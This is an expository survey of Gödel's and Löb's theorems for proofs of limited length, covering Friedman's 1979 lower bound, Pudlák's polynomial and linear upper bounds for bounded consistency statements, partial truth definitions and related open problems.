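# Gödel's and Löb's theorems for reasoners with limited proof length

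## Proofs about proofs, and how their length is counted

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, and Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, concern what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Roughly, Gödel's theorem is that a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is that such a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for those sentences φ that it already proves. Both theorems cover proofs of every finite length. People and computers can handle only a bounded number of symbols, and since the late 1970s logicians have asked what happens to the two theorems when only proofs up to some length n count. The answers depend on how a theory writes down numbers, how many symbols it takes to verify a proof, and other such details that can be ignored in the classical theorems.

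### Theories, codes and the provability predicate

A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof in a theory T, or T-proof, is a finite string of symbols that lists formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language.

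Because proofs are strings, they can be numbered. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, writes a formula or proof as a string of zeros and ones, puts a 1 in front, and reads the result as a binary number. This is its Gödel number, written ⌜φ⌝ for a formula φ. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with numbers. An arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) holds exactly when x is the number of a T-proof of the formula numbered y, and even a very weak theory can prove or refute it for any particular pair of numbers. Putting "there is an x" in front gives the provability predicate. The statement "some number codes a T-proof of φ" is usually written □φ. With ⊥ for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, the consistency sentence Con_T is ¬□⊥.

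Provability is asymmetric because □φ is an existential statement ("there is an x"). If φ has a T-proof, T proves □φ, because the proof can be written down and checked. If φ has no T-proof, no finite search through the numbers will establish that, and T may well fail to prove ¬□φ.

What the theorems need from □ comes down to three derivability conditions. Löb distilled them from a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts:

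- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D2 holds because joining a proof of an implication to a proof of its antecedent gives a proof of the consequent. D3 is D1 formalized inside T and is the hardest of the three to prove.

The conditions exclude some other ways of expressing provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a predicate that holds of φ when φ has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, this predicate holds of exactly the provable sentences. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, a theory can prove the consistency statement that uses Rosser's predicate in place of □. So Gödel's second theorem depends on how one expresses provability, and not only on which sentences are provable.

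### The two theorems without a limit on length

Gödel's second theorem, in general form: if T is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has a provability predicate that satisfies the conditions, then T does not prove Con_T. The argument starts from the diagonal lemma, which supplies, for any formula F(x) with one free variable, a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝). It is common to gloss D as "I have property F", though all the lemma delivers is a provable equivalence. Taking "is not provable" for F gives a sentence G with

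G ↔ ¬□G.

If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. Formalizing this argument in T, using D2 and D3, gives a T-proof of Con_T → G. If T also proved Con_T, it would prove G, so a consistent T does not prove Con_T.

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb showed that it always is, which follows from his more general theorem that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

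Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates how odd Löb's theorem is with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. One would like to claim at least that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. But if the theory proved that implication, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

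The proof is short. Suppose T proves □A → A.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. Line 1 is a theorem, so by D1 T also proves that its left-to-right half is a theorem: □(B → (□B → A)).
3. D2, used twice, moves the box inward: □B → (□□B → □A).
4. D3 gives □B → □□B.
5. Lines 3 and 4 give □B → □A, and the assumption □A → A turns this into □B → A.
6. But □B → A is the right-hand side of line 1, so T proves B.
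7. By D1 again, T proves □B.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give A.

Lines 2 and 7 turn an actual T-proof into a T-proof that such a proof exists. Line 4 does the same inside T for a hypothetical proof of B. When proof length is limited, the symbols needed for each of these steps must be counted.

Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is Con_T, so a theory that proves Con_T proves ⊥. Pianigiani (2025), in *Second incompleteness theorem*, also derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's in a few lines. If T does not prove A, then T together with ¬A is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem this larger theory does not prove its own consistency. Its consistency amounts to the claim that T does not prove A. Hence T does not prove ¬A → ¬□A, which is the contrapositive of □A → A.

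### What a limit on length changes

For a number n, let □_n φ be the sentence that φ has a proof of at most n symbols, and let Con_T(n) be the sentence that no T-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Con_T is about infinitely many possible proofs, but Con_T(n) is about finitely many, so one can in principle verify it by writing out every string of at most n symbols and checking that none is a proof of ⊥. Each check is a calculation that T can carry out. So if T is consistent and contains a little arithmetic, it proves each of Con_T(1), Con_T(2), Con_T(3) and so on, but not Con_T, the single sentence that covers them all.

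Gödel's theorem in its original form does not apply to Con_T(n), because the sentence is provable. The remaining question is how long its proof must be. A proof that checks every string of length at most n is impractically long. Over a two-letter alphabet there are 2^(n+1) − 2 non-empty strings of length at most n, which is about 2.5 × 10^30 for n = 100 and has about 301,000 decimal digits for n = 1,000,000. Pudlák found bounds between 1984 and 1987 showing that much shorter proofs exist.

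Reflection, the step from "φ is provable" to φ, changes in the same way. For any sentence φ and fixed n, if φ has a T-proof of at most n symbols, then T proves φ and therefore □_n φ → φ. If φ has no such proof, then T proves ¬□_n φ by a finite check of all proofs of at most n symbols, and □_n φ → φ follows. So T proves every instance of bounded reflection, even where φ is false. Replacing □ by □_n for a fixed n in Löb's theorem would therefore make every sentence provable, so that version of the theorem is false. A version for bounded proofs has to let the limit vary and track how it grows.

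### Symbols, lines and numerals

All this assumes that a proof's length is its number of symbols. Length can also be counted in lines, which may be the more natural measure for a mathematician reading a proof. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) treats both. A proof never has more lines than symbols, but it can have far fewer, because a single line may hold an enormous formula. Critch gives the example of a three-line proof whose first line would not fit on any physical computer.

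A more technical reason to count symbols is that the exhaustive check described above, though slow, can always decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The check no longer works with a limit of n lines, which leaves infinitely many candidate proofs because a line can be any length. Samuel Buss proved in 1991, for one version of a standard proof calculus, that no algorithm decides whether a given statement has a proof of at most n lines.

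Proofs in any of the usual systems for first-order logic can be translated into any other with at most a polynomial increase in length, so an answer such as "polynomial in n" does not depend on which system is used. The exception is a calculus without the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that every theorem can be proved without this rule. However, the proofs can become so much longer that no fixed number of iterated exponentials bounds the growth. For weak theories, consistency with respect to ordinary proofs is therefore a different notion from consistency with respect to cut-free proofs.

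Then there is the matter of writing down n itself. Textbooks of arithmetic name the number n by applying the successor symbol n times to 0, so the name of 5 is SSSSS0. In that notation the sentence Con_T(n) is itself longer than n symbols, and a proof of it cannot be shorter than the sentence. Pudlák therefore uses binary numerals, terms built by repeated doubling. The numeral for 13, which is 1101 in binary, is

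1 + 2·(0 + 2·(1 + 2·1)).

The length of such a term grows like log n. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so its term has around a hundred symbols, including plus signs and brackets, compared with a million and one in the old notation. Con_T(n) is then a sentence of about log n symbols that concerns proofs of up to n symbols. A proof whose length is polynomial in n is therefore exponentially long compared with the sentence it proves.

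### The theories

A handful of theories recur in this subject, listed here roughly from weak to strong.

- Robinson's arithmetic Q has seven axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and no induction at all.
- IΔ0 adds induction to Q, but only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded, as in "for every x below t".
- S^1_2, which Buss introduced in 1986, is a form of bounded arithmetic tied to efficient computation: if it proves that every x has a y with a given property that is simple to verify, then a polynomial-time algorithm finds such a y.
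- IΔ0+exp is IΔ0 with the further axiom that 2^x exists for every x.
- Peano arithmetic, PA, is Q with induction for every formula of the language, and is the standard theory of the natural numbers.
- Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, ZF, usually with the axiom of choice, is enough for practically all of ordinary mathematics.

The induction axiom of S^1_2 lets one conclude that a property holds of all x by showing that it holds of 0 and that it holds of x whenever it holds of half of x, rounded down. Reaching n from 0 then takes about log n steps, instead of the n steps of ordinary induction. The theory also replaces exponentiation with a slower-growing function, x#y, whose length in binary is roughly the product of the lengths of x and y. That is enough to handle formulas and proofs in a natural way, which is why Pudlák takes S^1_2 as the base theory in his 2017 paper.

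The derivability conditions are harder to establish in the weaker theories on the list. Pianigiani notes that Q proves only D1 of the three. IΔ0+exp proves D3 easily, and S^1_2 also proves it if one is careful about which formulas the argument uses.

### The expansion function

Combining two proofs by D2 adds almost nothing to their total length. If φ → ψ has a proof of a symbols and φ has a proof of b symbols, then ψ has a proof of a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant. In Critch's system, c does not depend on φ or ψ, because proofs can abbreviate long formulas.

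D1 and D3 are another matter. Suppose φ has a T-proof of n symbols. How many symbols does T need to prove that φ has such a proof? The function that bounds the answer is the expansion function. Harvey Friedman, the logician who began the study of bounded consistency, writes it h; Critch writes it E, and D3 then takes the form

□_n φ → □_{E(n)} □_n φ.

The direct way to prove that a proof of at most n symbols exists is to write out its code and check it line by line. Pudlák's 1998 chapter shows that even a theory as weak as Q can do this using at most polynomially many symbols in n, provided "has a proof of at most n symbols" is formalized suitably.

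It is less clear how fast this polynomial grows. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, recalls that he assumed squaring in 1979, and says he now expects something much closer to n, probably n times a logarithmic factor. Critch expects linear growth for real-world theorem provers, because efficient codes for proofs take linear space and checking a line mostly means comparing strings. Neither gives a proof. Critch's reasoning bounds the time a check takes, but a formal proof that the check succeeds could be longer than that. For a proof of 1,000 symbols, squaring gives a million symbols and n·log n gives about ten thousand, before any constant factors.

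The classical theorems allow proofs of any finite length, so how length is counted does not matter for them. Friedman remarks that once length is limited, such details of the actual formal system are "of paramount importance".

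## Friedman's 1979 lower bound: a theory needs long proofs of its own bounded consistency

Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, traces the study of proof length to a short paper Gödel published in 1936, which compares proofs of the same theorems in weaker and stronger theories. Friedman instead asked how many symbols a single theory T needs to prove Con_T(n). He gave a first answer in an unpublished manuscript of June 1979, "On the Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness Problems". Friedman (2006), in *My Forty Years On His Shoulders*, a lecture for the Gödel centenary, calls the result "finite second incompleteness". He revisited and improved the proof in a 2017 posting to FOM, a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

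Friedman wanted to take specific formal systems that correspond closely to how mathematicians actually work, and to calculate how many symbols a consistency proof in them must have. He was less interested in growth rates, the usual concern of people who study proof complexity. He tried to find specific numbers in the 1979 manuscript, but in 2017 he described the state of that project as "rather unclear" and left it for future research. He did prove a growth rate: for all sufficiently large n, a T-proof of Con_T(n) has at least about n^(1/4) symbols.

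### The argument

Let h be the expansion function of T, and let f be its inverse. If a proof has at most f(k) symbols, then T can prove within k symbols that it exists. For example, if h is squaring, f is the square root.

The claim is that if k is a large number that a short term can name, and T has no proof of a contradiction with k symbols or fewer, then T has no proof of Con_T(k) with f(k) symbols or fewer. Friedman ignores constant factors and negligible lengths throughout, calling a proof negligible if its length is at most polynomial in the size of T's axioms and of the term for k. With binary numerals, this means at most some power of log k.

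1. *The sentence.* The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence A for which T proves A ↔ ¬□_{f(k)} A. In words, A is equivalent to the claim that A has no T-proof of at most f(k) symbols. The proof of the equivalence is negligible.

2. *What a short proof of A would lead to.* Suppose A did have a T-proof of at most f(k) symbols. Adding the equivalence turns it into a proof of ¬□_{f(k)} A that is hardly any longer. But T can also check the proof of A and so prove □_{f(k)} A, which takes at most h(f(k)) = k symbols. Together these two proofs make a contradiction of about k symbols.

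3. *A has no short proof.* T has no contradiction of at most k symbols, by assumption. So A has no T-proof of at most f(k) symbols.

4. *Con_T(k) implies A, by a short proof.* The reasoning in step 2 can take place inside T. It then yields a T-proof that if A had a proof of at most f(k) symbols, there would be a contradiction of at most k symbols. Hence T proves Con_T(k) → ¬□_{f(k)} A, and by the equivalence it proves Con_T(k) → A. This proof only talks about a hypothetical proof of A and never writes one out, so it is negligible too.

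5. *Con_T(k) has no short proof.* If T proved Con_T(k) in f(k) symbols, adding the short proof from step 4 would give a proof of A of about f(k) symbols. By step 3 there is none.

Gödel's own proof has the same structure, with the sentence G in place of A, but G has no T-proof at all. A does have one, because T can prove the right-hand side of the equivalence by an exhaustive check, and A follows. So A is true and provable, but all its proofs are longer than f(k).

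The argument uses the expansion function's bound twice. Step 3 requires that the bound hold for T, which is the bounded counterpart of D1. Step 4 reasons inside T, so it requires that T prove the bound, which is the counterpart of D3. Friedman does not list this second requirement as a separate assumption, though his proof uses it. Pudlak makes it an explicit hypothesis in the 1998 chapter.

That chapter also shows that the lengths Friedman ignores do not reduce the growth rate. The contradiction in step 2 is slightly longer than k symbols because it contains both the proof of A and the verification of that proof. Pudlák therefore works with consistency up to a constant multiple of the original limit. The remaining pieces add at most a power of log n, which any fixed positive power of n eventually exceeds.

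Friedman's proof assumes only that T has no contradiction of up to k symbols, which is weaker than assuming that T is consistent. A T-proof of Con_T(k) with fewer than f(k) symbols would therefore imply that T has a contradiction of about k symbols. An inconsistent theory may well have a short proof of its own consistency.

### How the expansion function sets the bound

Since the lower bound is the inverse of h, showing that T can prove in fewer symbols that a proof exists gives a larger lower bound on the number of symbols T needs to prove Con_T(k).

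In 1979 Friedman took h to be squaring and applied it twice in his argument. Squaring a number twice raises it to the fourth power, so his bound was the inverse, k^(1/4). The argument above applies h only once and so gives k^(1/2). The 2006 lecture mentions the square root as the result of "a more careful version of the argument", and in 2017 Friedman remarked that Pudlák deserves the credit for this improvement.

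The value of h affects the bound more than how many times the argument uses h. For k = 10^12, Con_T(k) is the sentence that no contradiction has a proof of a trillion symbols or fewer. Ignoring constants, the bounds for this k are as follows.

| Expansion function | Times applied | Lower bound for Con_T(k) | Symbols for k = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | twice | k^(1/4) | 1,000 |
| n² | once | k^(1/2) | 1,000,000 |
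| n·log₂ n | once | about k / log₂ k | about 29 billion |

The last row uses the kind of estimate Friedman came to prefer by 2017. To establish it, he suggested picking a function h close to n and trying to show by induction that every proof of n symbols has a verification of at most h(n) symbols. The difficulty is in verifying the proof's last step. If checking a new step takes about as many symbols as reading everything before it, the total grows like n². To do better, one needs a short way to refer back to the earlier lines on which the new step depends. Friedman suspected that Pudlák had gone into this in detail, and he asked whether h might also have lower bounds, which would limit how far the method can go.

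None of the numbers in the table is a proven bound for an actual theory. The binary name of 10^12 has 40 digits, so a "negligible" piece of 40² = 1,600 symbols would be longer than the whole bound in the first row. If the true expansion function were 100·n² instead of n², the million in the second row would shrink to 100,000. Such corrections stop mattering for large enough k, but they may matter a great deal in the trillion-symbol case, so the proof does not directly give the hard numbers Friedman wanted. Getting them would require writing down a particular formal system and counting symbols.

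The growth rate is much more robust. Buss gives a version of the argument in which the expansion function can be any polynomial, say n^c. The sentence then concerns proofs of at most n^δ symbols, for some small δ. If it had such a proof, T could confirm this in about n^(δc) symbols, which is less than n if δ < 1/c. So a cubic expansion function, instead of a quadratic one, would still give every exponent below one third. The expansion function is at most polynomial even for very weak theories, so some positive exponent always works.

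Pudlák's chapter credits the general theorem to Friedman and to his own work. It applies to any consistent theory T that contains Robinson's arithmetic Q and whose axioms can be recognized efficiently given a suitable certificate. For each such theory, there is some ε > 0 such that every T-proof of Con_T(n) has more than n^ε symbols. Pudlák later raised the bound almost to n for a proof calculus with one extra rule.

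The lower bound would be trivial if the expansion function were exponential. With h(n) = 2^n, f(k) would be log₂ k, and the argument would show only that a proof of Con_T(10^12) needs about 40 symbols, which is shorter than the sentence Con_T(10^12) itself.

With a polynomial expansion function, the shortest proof of a bounded consistency sentence can be far longer than the sentence itself. Buss points out that a short formula can define a very large number to serve as the length limit. For example, the binary numeral for 10^1000 has 3,322 digits, so Con_T(10^1000) would fit on a few pages. By the square-root estimate, its shortest T-proof has around 10^500 symbols, too many for any physical medium to hold. T nevertheless proves the sentence, which is true if T is consistent.

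These results depend on measuring proof length in symbols. Let Con_T^step(n) be the sentence stating that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n lines. Buss lists as an open problem whether T-proofs of this sentence must have at least n^ε lines, for theories such as Peano arithmetic. The answer may depend on the choice of axioms. He notes that such a bound can fail for some formalizations of Peano arithmetic, for example if we add every true sum and product of numerals as an axiom.

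### Gödel's second theorem from the bound

Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's bound in a few lines, as Pudlák showed in 2017, even though the bound is about sentences that T proves and the theorem is about one that T does not prove.

Con_T can be written as "for every x, Con_T(x)". If T proved this with a proof of m symbols, then substituting the numeral for any particular n would give a proof of Con_T(n) with m symbols plus some multiple of log n, where m does not depend on n. But if T is consistent, every proof in T of Con_T(n) has more than n^ε symbols, and n^ε eventually exceeds m plus any multiple of log n. So a consistent T does not prove Con_T.

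Suppose, for instance, that someone claimed to have a T-proof of Con_T with a million symbols. For n = 10^40 the binary numeral has 133 digits, so substituting it would give a proof of Con_T(10^40) of a little over a million symbols. Even the weakest estimate in the table, the fourth root, requires ten billion. (At n = 10^12 the same estimate requires only 1,000 symbols, and there is no conflict yet. The argument needs n to be large compared with the supposed proof.)

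Friedman's bound also shows that a consistent theory T of the kind described above cannot have a proof of Con_T(n) of length, say, (log n)² for every n. Gödel's theorem leaves this possibility open, because it rules out only a single proof of Con_T, not a different proof of Con_T(n) for each n.

Pudlák calls this route to Gödel's theorem "certainly not natural", though he has found the method useful for weak theories. He grants that the derivation is a reason to regard Friedman's bound as the finite version of Gödel's theorem, but he prefers to keep that name for an unproved statement about the length of one theory's proofs of another theory's bounded consistency. In his view, the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no theory can prove the consistency of all the others. He does not think it matters that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, because such a proof would be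 useless to anyone who did not already believe the theory.

### The question Friedman left

A T-proof of Con_T(n) must have at least n^ε symbols. This lower bound is far below the length of a proof by exhaustive check, which is exponential in n.

Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is polynomial in n. Complexity theorists usually count polynomial growth as feasible, so he was asking whether a theory can feasibly prove that none of its proofs up to a given length derives a contradiction. By analogy with Gödel's theorem, one would expect the answer to be no, and Pudlák calls this the natural conjecture.

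A positive answer would give little reason to trust T, as a 2018 post to the FOM list points out in a discussion titled *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Nelson, a mathematician, doubted the consistency of Peano arithmetic). People who find T-proofs convincing presumably accept Con_T already. But a positive answer would mean the analogy with Gödel's theorem fails at exactly the lengths that a person or a computer could handle. Pudlák showed in the mid-1980s that the answer is yes for a large class of theories, including Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

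## Pudlák's bounds of 1984 to 1987: the proofs are long, but only polynomially

Pudlák answered Friedman's question in a paper for the 1984 Logic Colloquium, *On the Length of Proofs of Finitistic Consistency Statements in First Order Theories* (1986). The paper gives a lower bound of the kind Friedman had found and a polynomial upper bound. A sequel, *Improved Bounds to the Length of Proofs of Finitistic Consistency Statements* (1987), brings the two bounds close together for a proof calculus with one extra rule.

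The lower bound holds if T is consistent, extends S^1_2 and has axioms that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognize. The upper bound holds if T also has finitely many axioms and is sequential, which means roughly that it can code any finite sequence of its own objects as a single object. Even very weak fragments of arithmetic and set theory are sequential. Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZF have infinitely many axioms, but these come from schemas, which are templates into which one can put any formula. Pudlák's upper bound also covers schemas of a certain form, including those of PA and ZF.

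| Length of the shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) | Further conditions on T | Proof calculus | Value for n = 10^12, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than n^ε, for some ε > 0 | none | any usual one | depends on ε |
| at most a polynomial in n | sequential, with finitely many axioms; also PA and ZF | any usual one | depends on the polynomial |
| at least of order n/(log n)² | none | with Rosser's C-rule | about 6 × 10^8 |
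| at most of order n | sequential, with finitely many axioms | with Rosser's C-rule | 10^12 |

For a trillion-symbol limit, then, the last two bounds differ by a factor of about 1,600, apart from unknown constants.

### A truth definition for formulas of limited depth

The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is false. This argument does not work inside T for all of T's proofs because, by Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem, no formula of T defines truth for every sentence of T.

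But a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited depth, where depth is the number of connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another. The formula ∀x(x = 0 → ¬(x = 1)), for instance, has depth 3. For each fixed d, T does have a formula True_d that works for sentences of depth at most d. This is a partial truth definition. For every such sentence φ, T proves

True_d(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

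T also proves Tarski's conditions, which reduce the truth of a compound formula to the truth of its parts. To handle quantifiers, True_d must cover formulas with free variables, so it must refer to a sequence of values for those variables. This is why T has to be sequential.

Pudlák's 1998 chapter then proves Con_T(n) inside T as follows.

1. *Depth.* Choose d large enough for every formula in a proof of n symbols. Taking d = n is certainly enough.
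2. *Axioms.* For each axiom φ, T proves φ, so by the equivalence above it proves True_d(⌜φ⌝).
3. *Rules.* By Tarski's condition for implication, α → β is true exactly if the truth of α implies the truth of β. So if α and α → β are both true, β is true. The other rules are similar.
4. *Induction over the proof.* Let I(x) be the claim that every formula in a T-proof of depth at most d and size at most x is true. From the facts about axioms and rules, T derives I(0) and the implication from I(x) to I(x + 1), and goes on to derive I(n).
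5. *The contradiction.* T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it proves that True_d does not hold of ⌜0 = 1⌝. Given I(n), no proof of at most n symbols can contain 0 = 1. This is Con_T(n).

PA has infinitely many axioms, so a proof in PA cannot check them one at a time as in step 2. It can instead apply induction to the formula True_d, and this single instance of the schema shows that every induction axiom of depth at most d is true.

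None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem, because each n requires its own truth definition and so its own proof. One participant in *Provability of Consistency*, a discussion on the FOM list, points out that a single PA-proof for all n would need a truth predicate True_d in which d is a variable, and PA has no such predicate. Andrzej Mostowski had already used partial truth definitions in 1952 to show that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) uses the standard proof of his theorem as an example of reasoning that does not fit into any one finite fragment of PA. Pudlák added an estimate of how many symbols the argument takes.

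### Keeping the truth definition short

Writing out the truth definitions directly would make the estimate exponential. Tarski's conditions define True_(d+1) from True_d, and the condition for an implication refers to the truth of two formulas, so each level would contain at least two copies of the level below. True_100 would then contain about 10^30 copies of the definition for atomic formulas.

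To avoid this, one rewrites the condition so that it mentions the level below only once. Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff published a way to do this in 1979 for languages with a symbol for "if and only if", and Robert Solovay found one that does not need the symbol. Solovay's method is to define truth values instead of truth. Let F_d(z, w) mean that w is a truth value of the formula z, where 0 stands for true and anything else for false. If a is the implication from b to c, the condition for F_(d+1)(a, y) can be

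∀u ∀v [ ∀z ∀w ( ((z = b ∧ w = u) ∨ (z = c ∧ w = v)) → F_d(z, w) ) → ( y = 0 ↔ (u = 0 → v = 0) ) ].

The inner part uses a single occurrence of F_d to make u a truth value of b and v a truth value of c. The final part uses u and v to compute the truth value of the implication. True_d(x) is then F_d(x, 0).

Each level now adds only a fixed amount of text, so the definition's length is proportional to d if it reuses variable names. T still has to prove Tarski's conditions at every level up to d. The proof at each level takes a number of symbols proportional to the length of the formulas involved, so the total is of order d². Since d is at most n, everything so far has length polynomial in n.

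The number of alternations between "for all" and "there is" can also serve as the measure of complexity, instead of depth. For sequential theories, *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (2018) develops partial truth definitions that limit this number.

### Reaching n with little or no induction

Step 4 requires I(n) only for one particular n, so T can prove it without an induction axiom for the complicated formula I(x), which a weak theory may not have. T derives I(1) from I(0), then I(2) from I(1), and so on. This takes n short steps, which is enough for a polynomial bound.

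There is a much faster way, also due to Solovay. Define a new formula J(x) as

for every z, if I(z) then I(z + x).

Taking z = 0 shows that J(x) implies I(x). J holds for 0 and 1, because I(z) implies I(z + 1). If J holds for x and y, it also holds for x + y, because I(z) implies I(z + x), which implies I(z + x + y). T can therefore prove J(n), and hence I(n), by doubling and adding 1 according to the binary digits of n. For n = 10^12, this takes about 40 doublings instead of a trillion single steps. For a fixed formula I, the resulting proof of I(n) has about (log n)² symbols.

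The argument uses the associative law for addition, which Robinson's Q does not prove, so Q requires extra work. Apart from that, T uses no induction. A formula, such as I, is called inductive if T proves that it holds of 0, and of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. An inductive formula is a cut if T also proves that whenever it holds of x, it holds of everything smaller than x.

### From polynomial to linear

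In step 1, d can be smaller than n. Krajíček and Pudlák showed in the late 1980s that every formula in a shortest proof of a short sentence has depth at most about the square root of the proof's length.

To see why, suppose a shortest proof contains a formula of depth D, and follow its most deeply nested branch down to an atomic formula. Axioms and rules only constrain the top few levels of a formula, so if a subformula on this branch never appeared near the top of a line of the proof, we could replace it everywhere with something short, such as 0 = 0, and get a shorter proof. The proof must therefore contain separate copies of subformulas whose depths run up to D in steps of some fixed size. Together these copies have at least a constant times D² symbols, so in a proof of n symbols, D is at most a constant times √n.

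A proof of a contradiction that is a trillion symbols long therefore has a version with depth on the order of a million. A truth definition for depth d takes about d² symbols, so one for depth √n takes on the order of n. The shortcut through J keeps the induction shorter than that. This is how Pudlák obtained the linear upper bound for sequential theories with finitely many axioms.

The lower bound in the same calculus is almost linear, so neither the size of the truth definitions nor the bound on depth can be improved much. For example, if truth definitions for depth d needed only d^1.9 symbols, Con_T(n) would have proofs of order n^0.95, which is below n/(log n)² for large n. If the depth of a shortest proof were at most n^0.49, the total would be n^0.98, which is also too short. This is an odd way to prove a fact about the depth of formulas, and Pudlák thinks there should be direct arguments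 for both limits.

### Rosser's C-rule

The sharper lower bound comes from a better estimate of the expansion function, as Friedman suspected. A bound of n/(log n)² corresponds to an expansion function of about n·(log n)², whereas Friedman guessed n·log n in 2017. To get this bound, Pudlák added a rule due to Rosser to first-order logic: from ∃x φ(x), infer φ(c), where c is a new constant.

Mathematicians often use the C-rule when they write "let c be such a number". In a standard Hilbert-style calculus without the rule, one has to write every intermediate result ψ about the number as φ(x) → ψ, and can use ∃x φ(x) to drop the assumption only at the end. If φ has 10,000 symbols and the argument about x runs for 500 lines, repeating φ takes five million symbols. With the C-rule, one states φ(c) once and then refers to the number as c.

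This matters for the expansion function because a verification of a long proof must keep referring back to earlier results. However, it is not clear whether the rule shortens proofs by more than a constant factor. Pudlák says in the 1998 chapter that he could not prove a speed-up over the ordinary calculus. He adds in his 2017 paper that the same lower bound is probably true for systems that can simulate the rule, such as natural deduction, where one can make an assumption and argue from it without repeating it in each line. For the ordinary Hilbert calculus, he states the bound n^ε.

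In the 2018 FOM discussion about Nelson, Timothy Chow asked about the sentence that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than 2^1000 symbols. He was not sure that PA could prove this sentence in fewer than 2^1000 symbols. Alasdair Urquhart replied with Pudlák's 1987 lower bound. For n = 2^1000, (log n)² is a million, so n/(log n)² is about 2^980. Unless the constant is absurdly small, a PA-proof of the sentence in the calculus covered by that bound is therefore far too long to write down. But the two bounds do not answer Chow's question, because 2^980 is less than 2^1000 and the polynomial upper bound for PA may be well above 2^1000.

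### Axioms can matter more than theorems

The upper bound's conditions on a theory's axioms may be essential. Fedor Pakhomov suggested this problem to Pudlák, whose 2017 paper gives a theory that, if a conjecture is true, has only very long proofs of its own bounded consistency. The conjecture is that for every theory S of the kind considered here, there is another theory T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n).

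Given S and T, we form S′ by adding to S, for each number N, the axiom "N is not the code of a T-proof of a contradiction". T is consistent, so all these axioms are true, and S can prove each one by a calculation. S′ therefore has exactly the same theorems as S, but the extra axioms make its bounded consistency a different statement. If T had a proof of a contradiction with n symbols, S could prove that it is one, which would contradict an axiom of S′. A short proof of a contradiction in T would thus lead to a fairly short one in S′.

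So a proof of Con_S′(m), for a suitable m polynomial in n, gives a proof of Con_T(n). If S′ had polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency, S would have them too, because a short calculation in S can replace each added axiom. S would then have polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), which contradicts the choice of T.

If S is sequential and has finitely many axioms, S has short proofs of Con_S(n), but S′ has no short proofs of Con_S′(n), even though the two theories prove the same sentences. How a theory is presented therefore matters, as it does with Rosser's provability predicate. But the example is artificial and does not affect PA or ZF.

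### When lines are counted instead

Much less is known about the number of lines in a proof of Con_T(n). In the 1986 paper, Pudlák mentions an idea of Jan Krajíček's for a lower bound of a constant times log n. For n = 10^12, this bound is about 40 lines times the constant, compared with hundreds of millions of symbols.

Converting a bound on symbols into a bound on lines is difficult. In *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, Krajíček and Pudlák (1988) find a reasonable bound on the number of symbols in terms of the number of lines when the language has no function symbols. With function symbols such as + and ·, a line can contain very large terms, which makes the comparison much more complicated.

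Georg Kreisel conjectured that if there is some k such that PA proves φ(n) in at most k lines for every n, then PA also proves ∀x φ(x). Here the numeral for n is written with n successor symbols. Since PA does not prove ∀x Con_PA(x), the conjecture implies that no fixed number of lines is enough to prove Con_PA(n) for every n when n is written this way.

Tohru Miyatake proved the conjecture in 1980 for finite fragments of arithmetic. Pudlák's chapter sketches a different proof. It first turns a proof of k lines into a cut-free one, with a number of lines that depends only on k and φ. The cut-free proof can follow only finitely many patterns of rules. For each pattern, one treats the numeral as an unknown and looks for the most general term that fits. This term is either a particular numeral below some limit L or S…S(y), with at most L successor symbols in front of a variable y. If n is larger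 than L, only the second case is possible, so the same pattern proves φ for all sufficiently large numbers. A finite fragment can check the remaining numbers separately.

This method does not extend to PA, because the induction schema puts conditions on terms that cannot be written as equations of the required kind. By 1998, Matthias Baaz and Pudlák had got only as far as a subtheory with induction for existential formulas. Whether Kreisel's conjecture holds also seems to depend on how one formalizes PA.

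### Contradictions in nonstandard models

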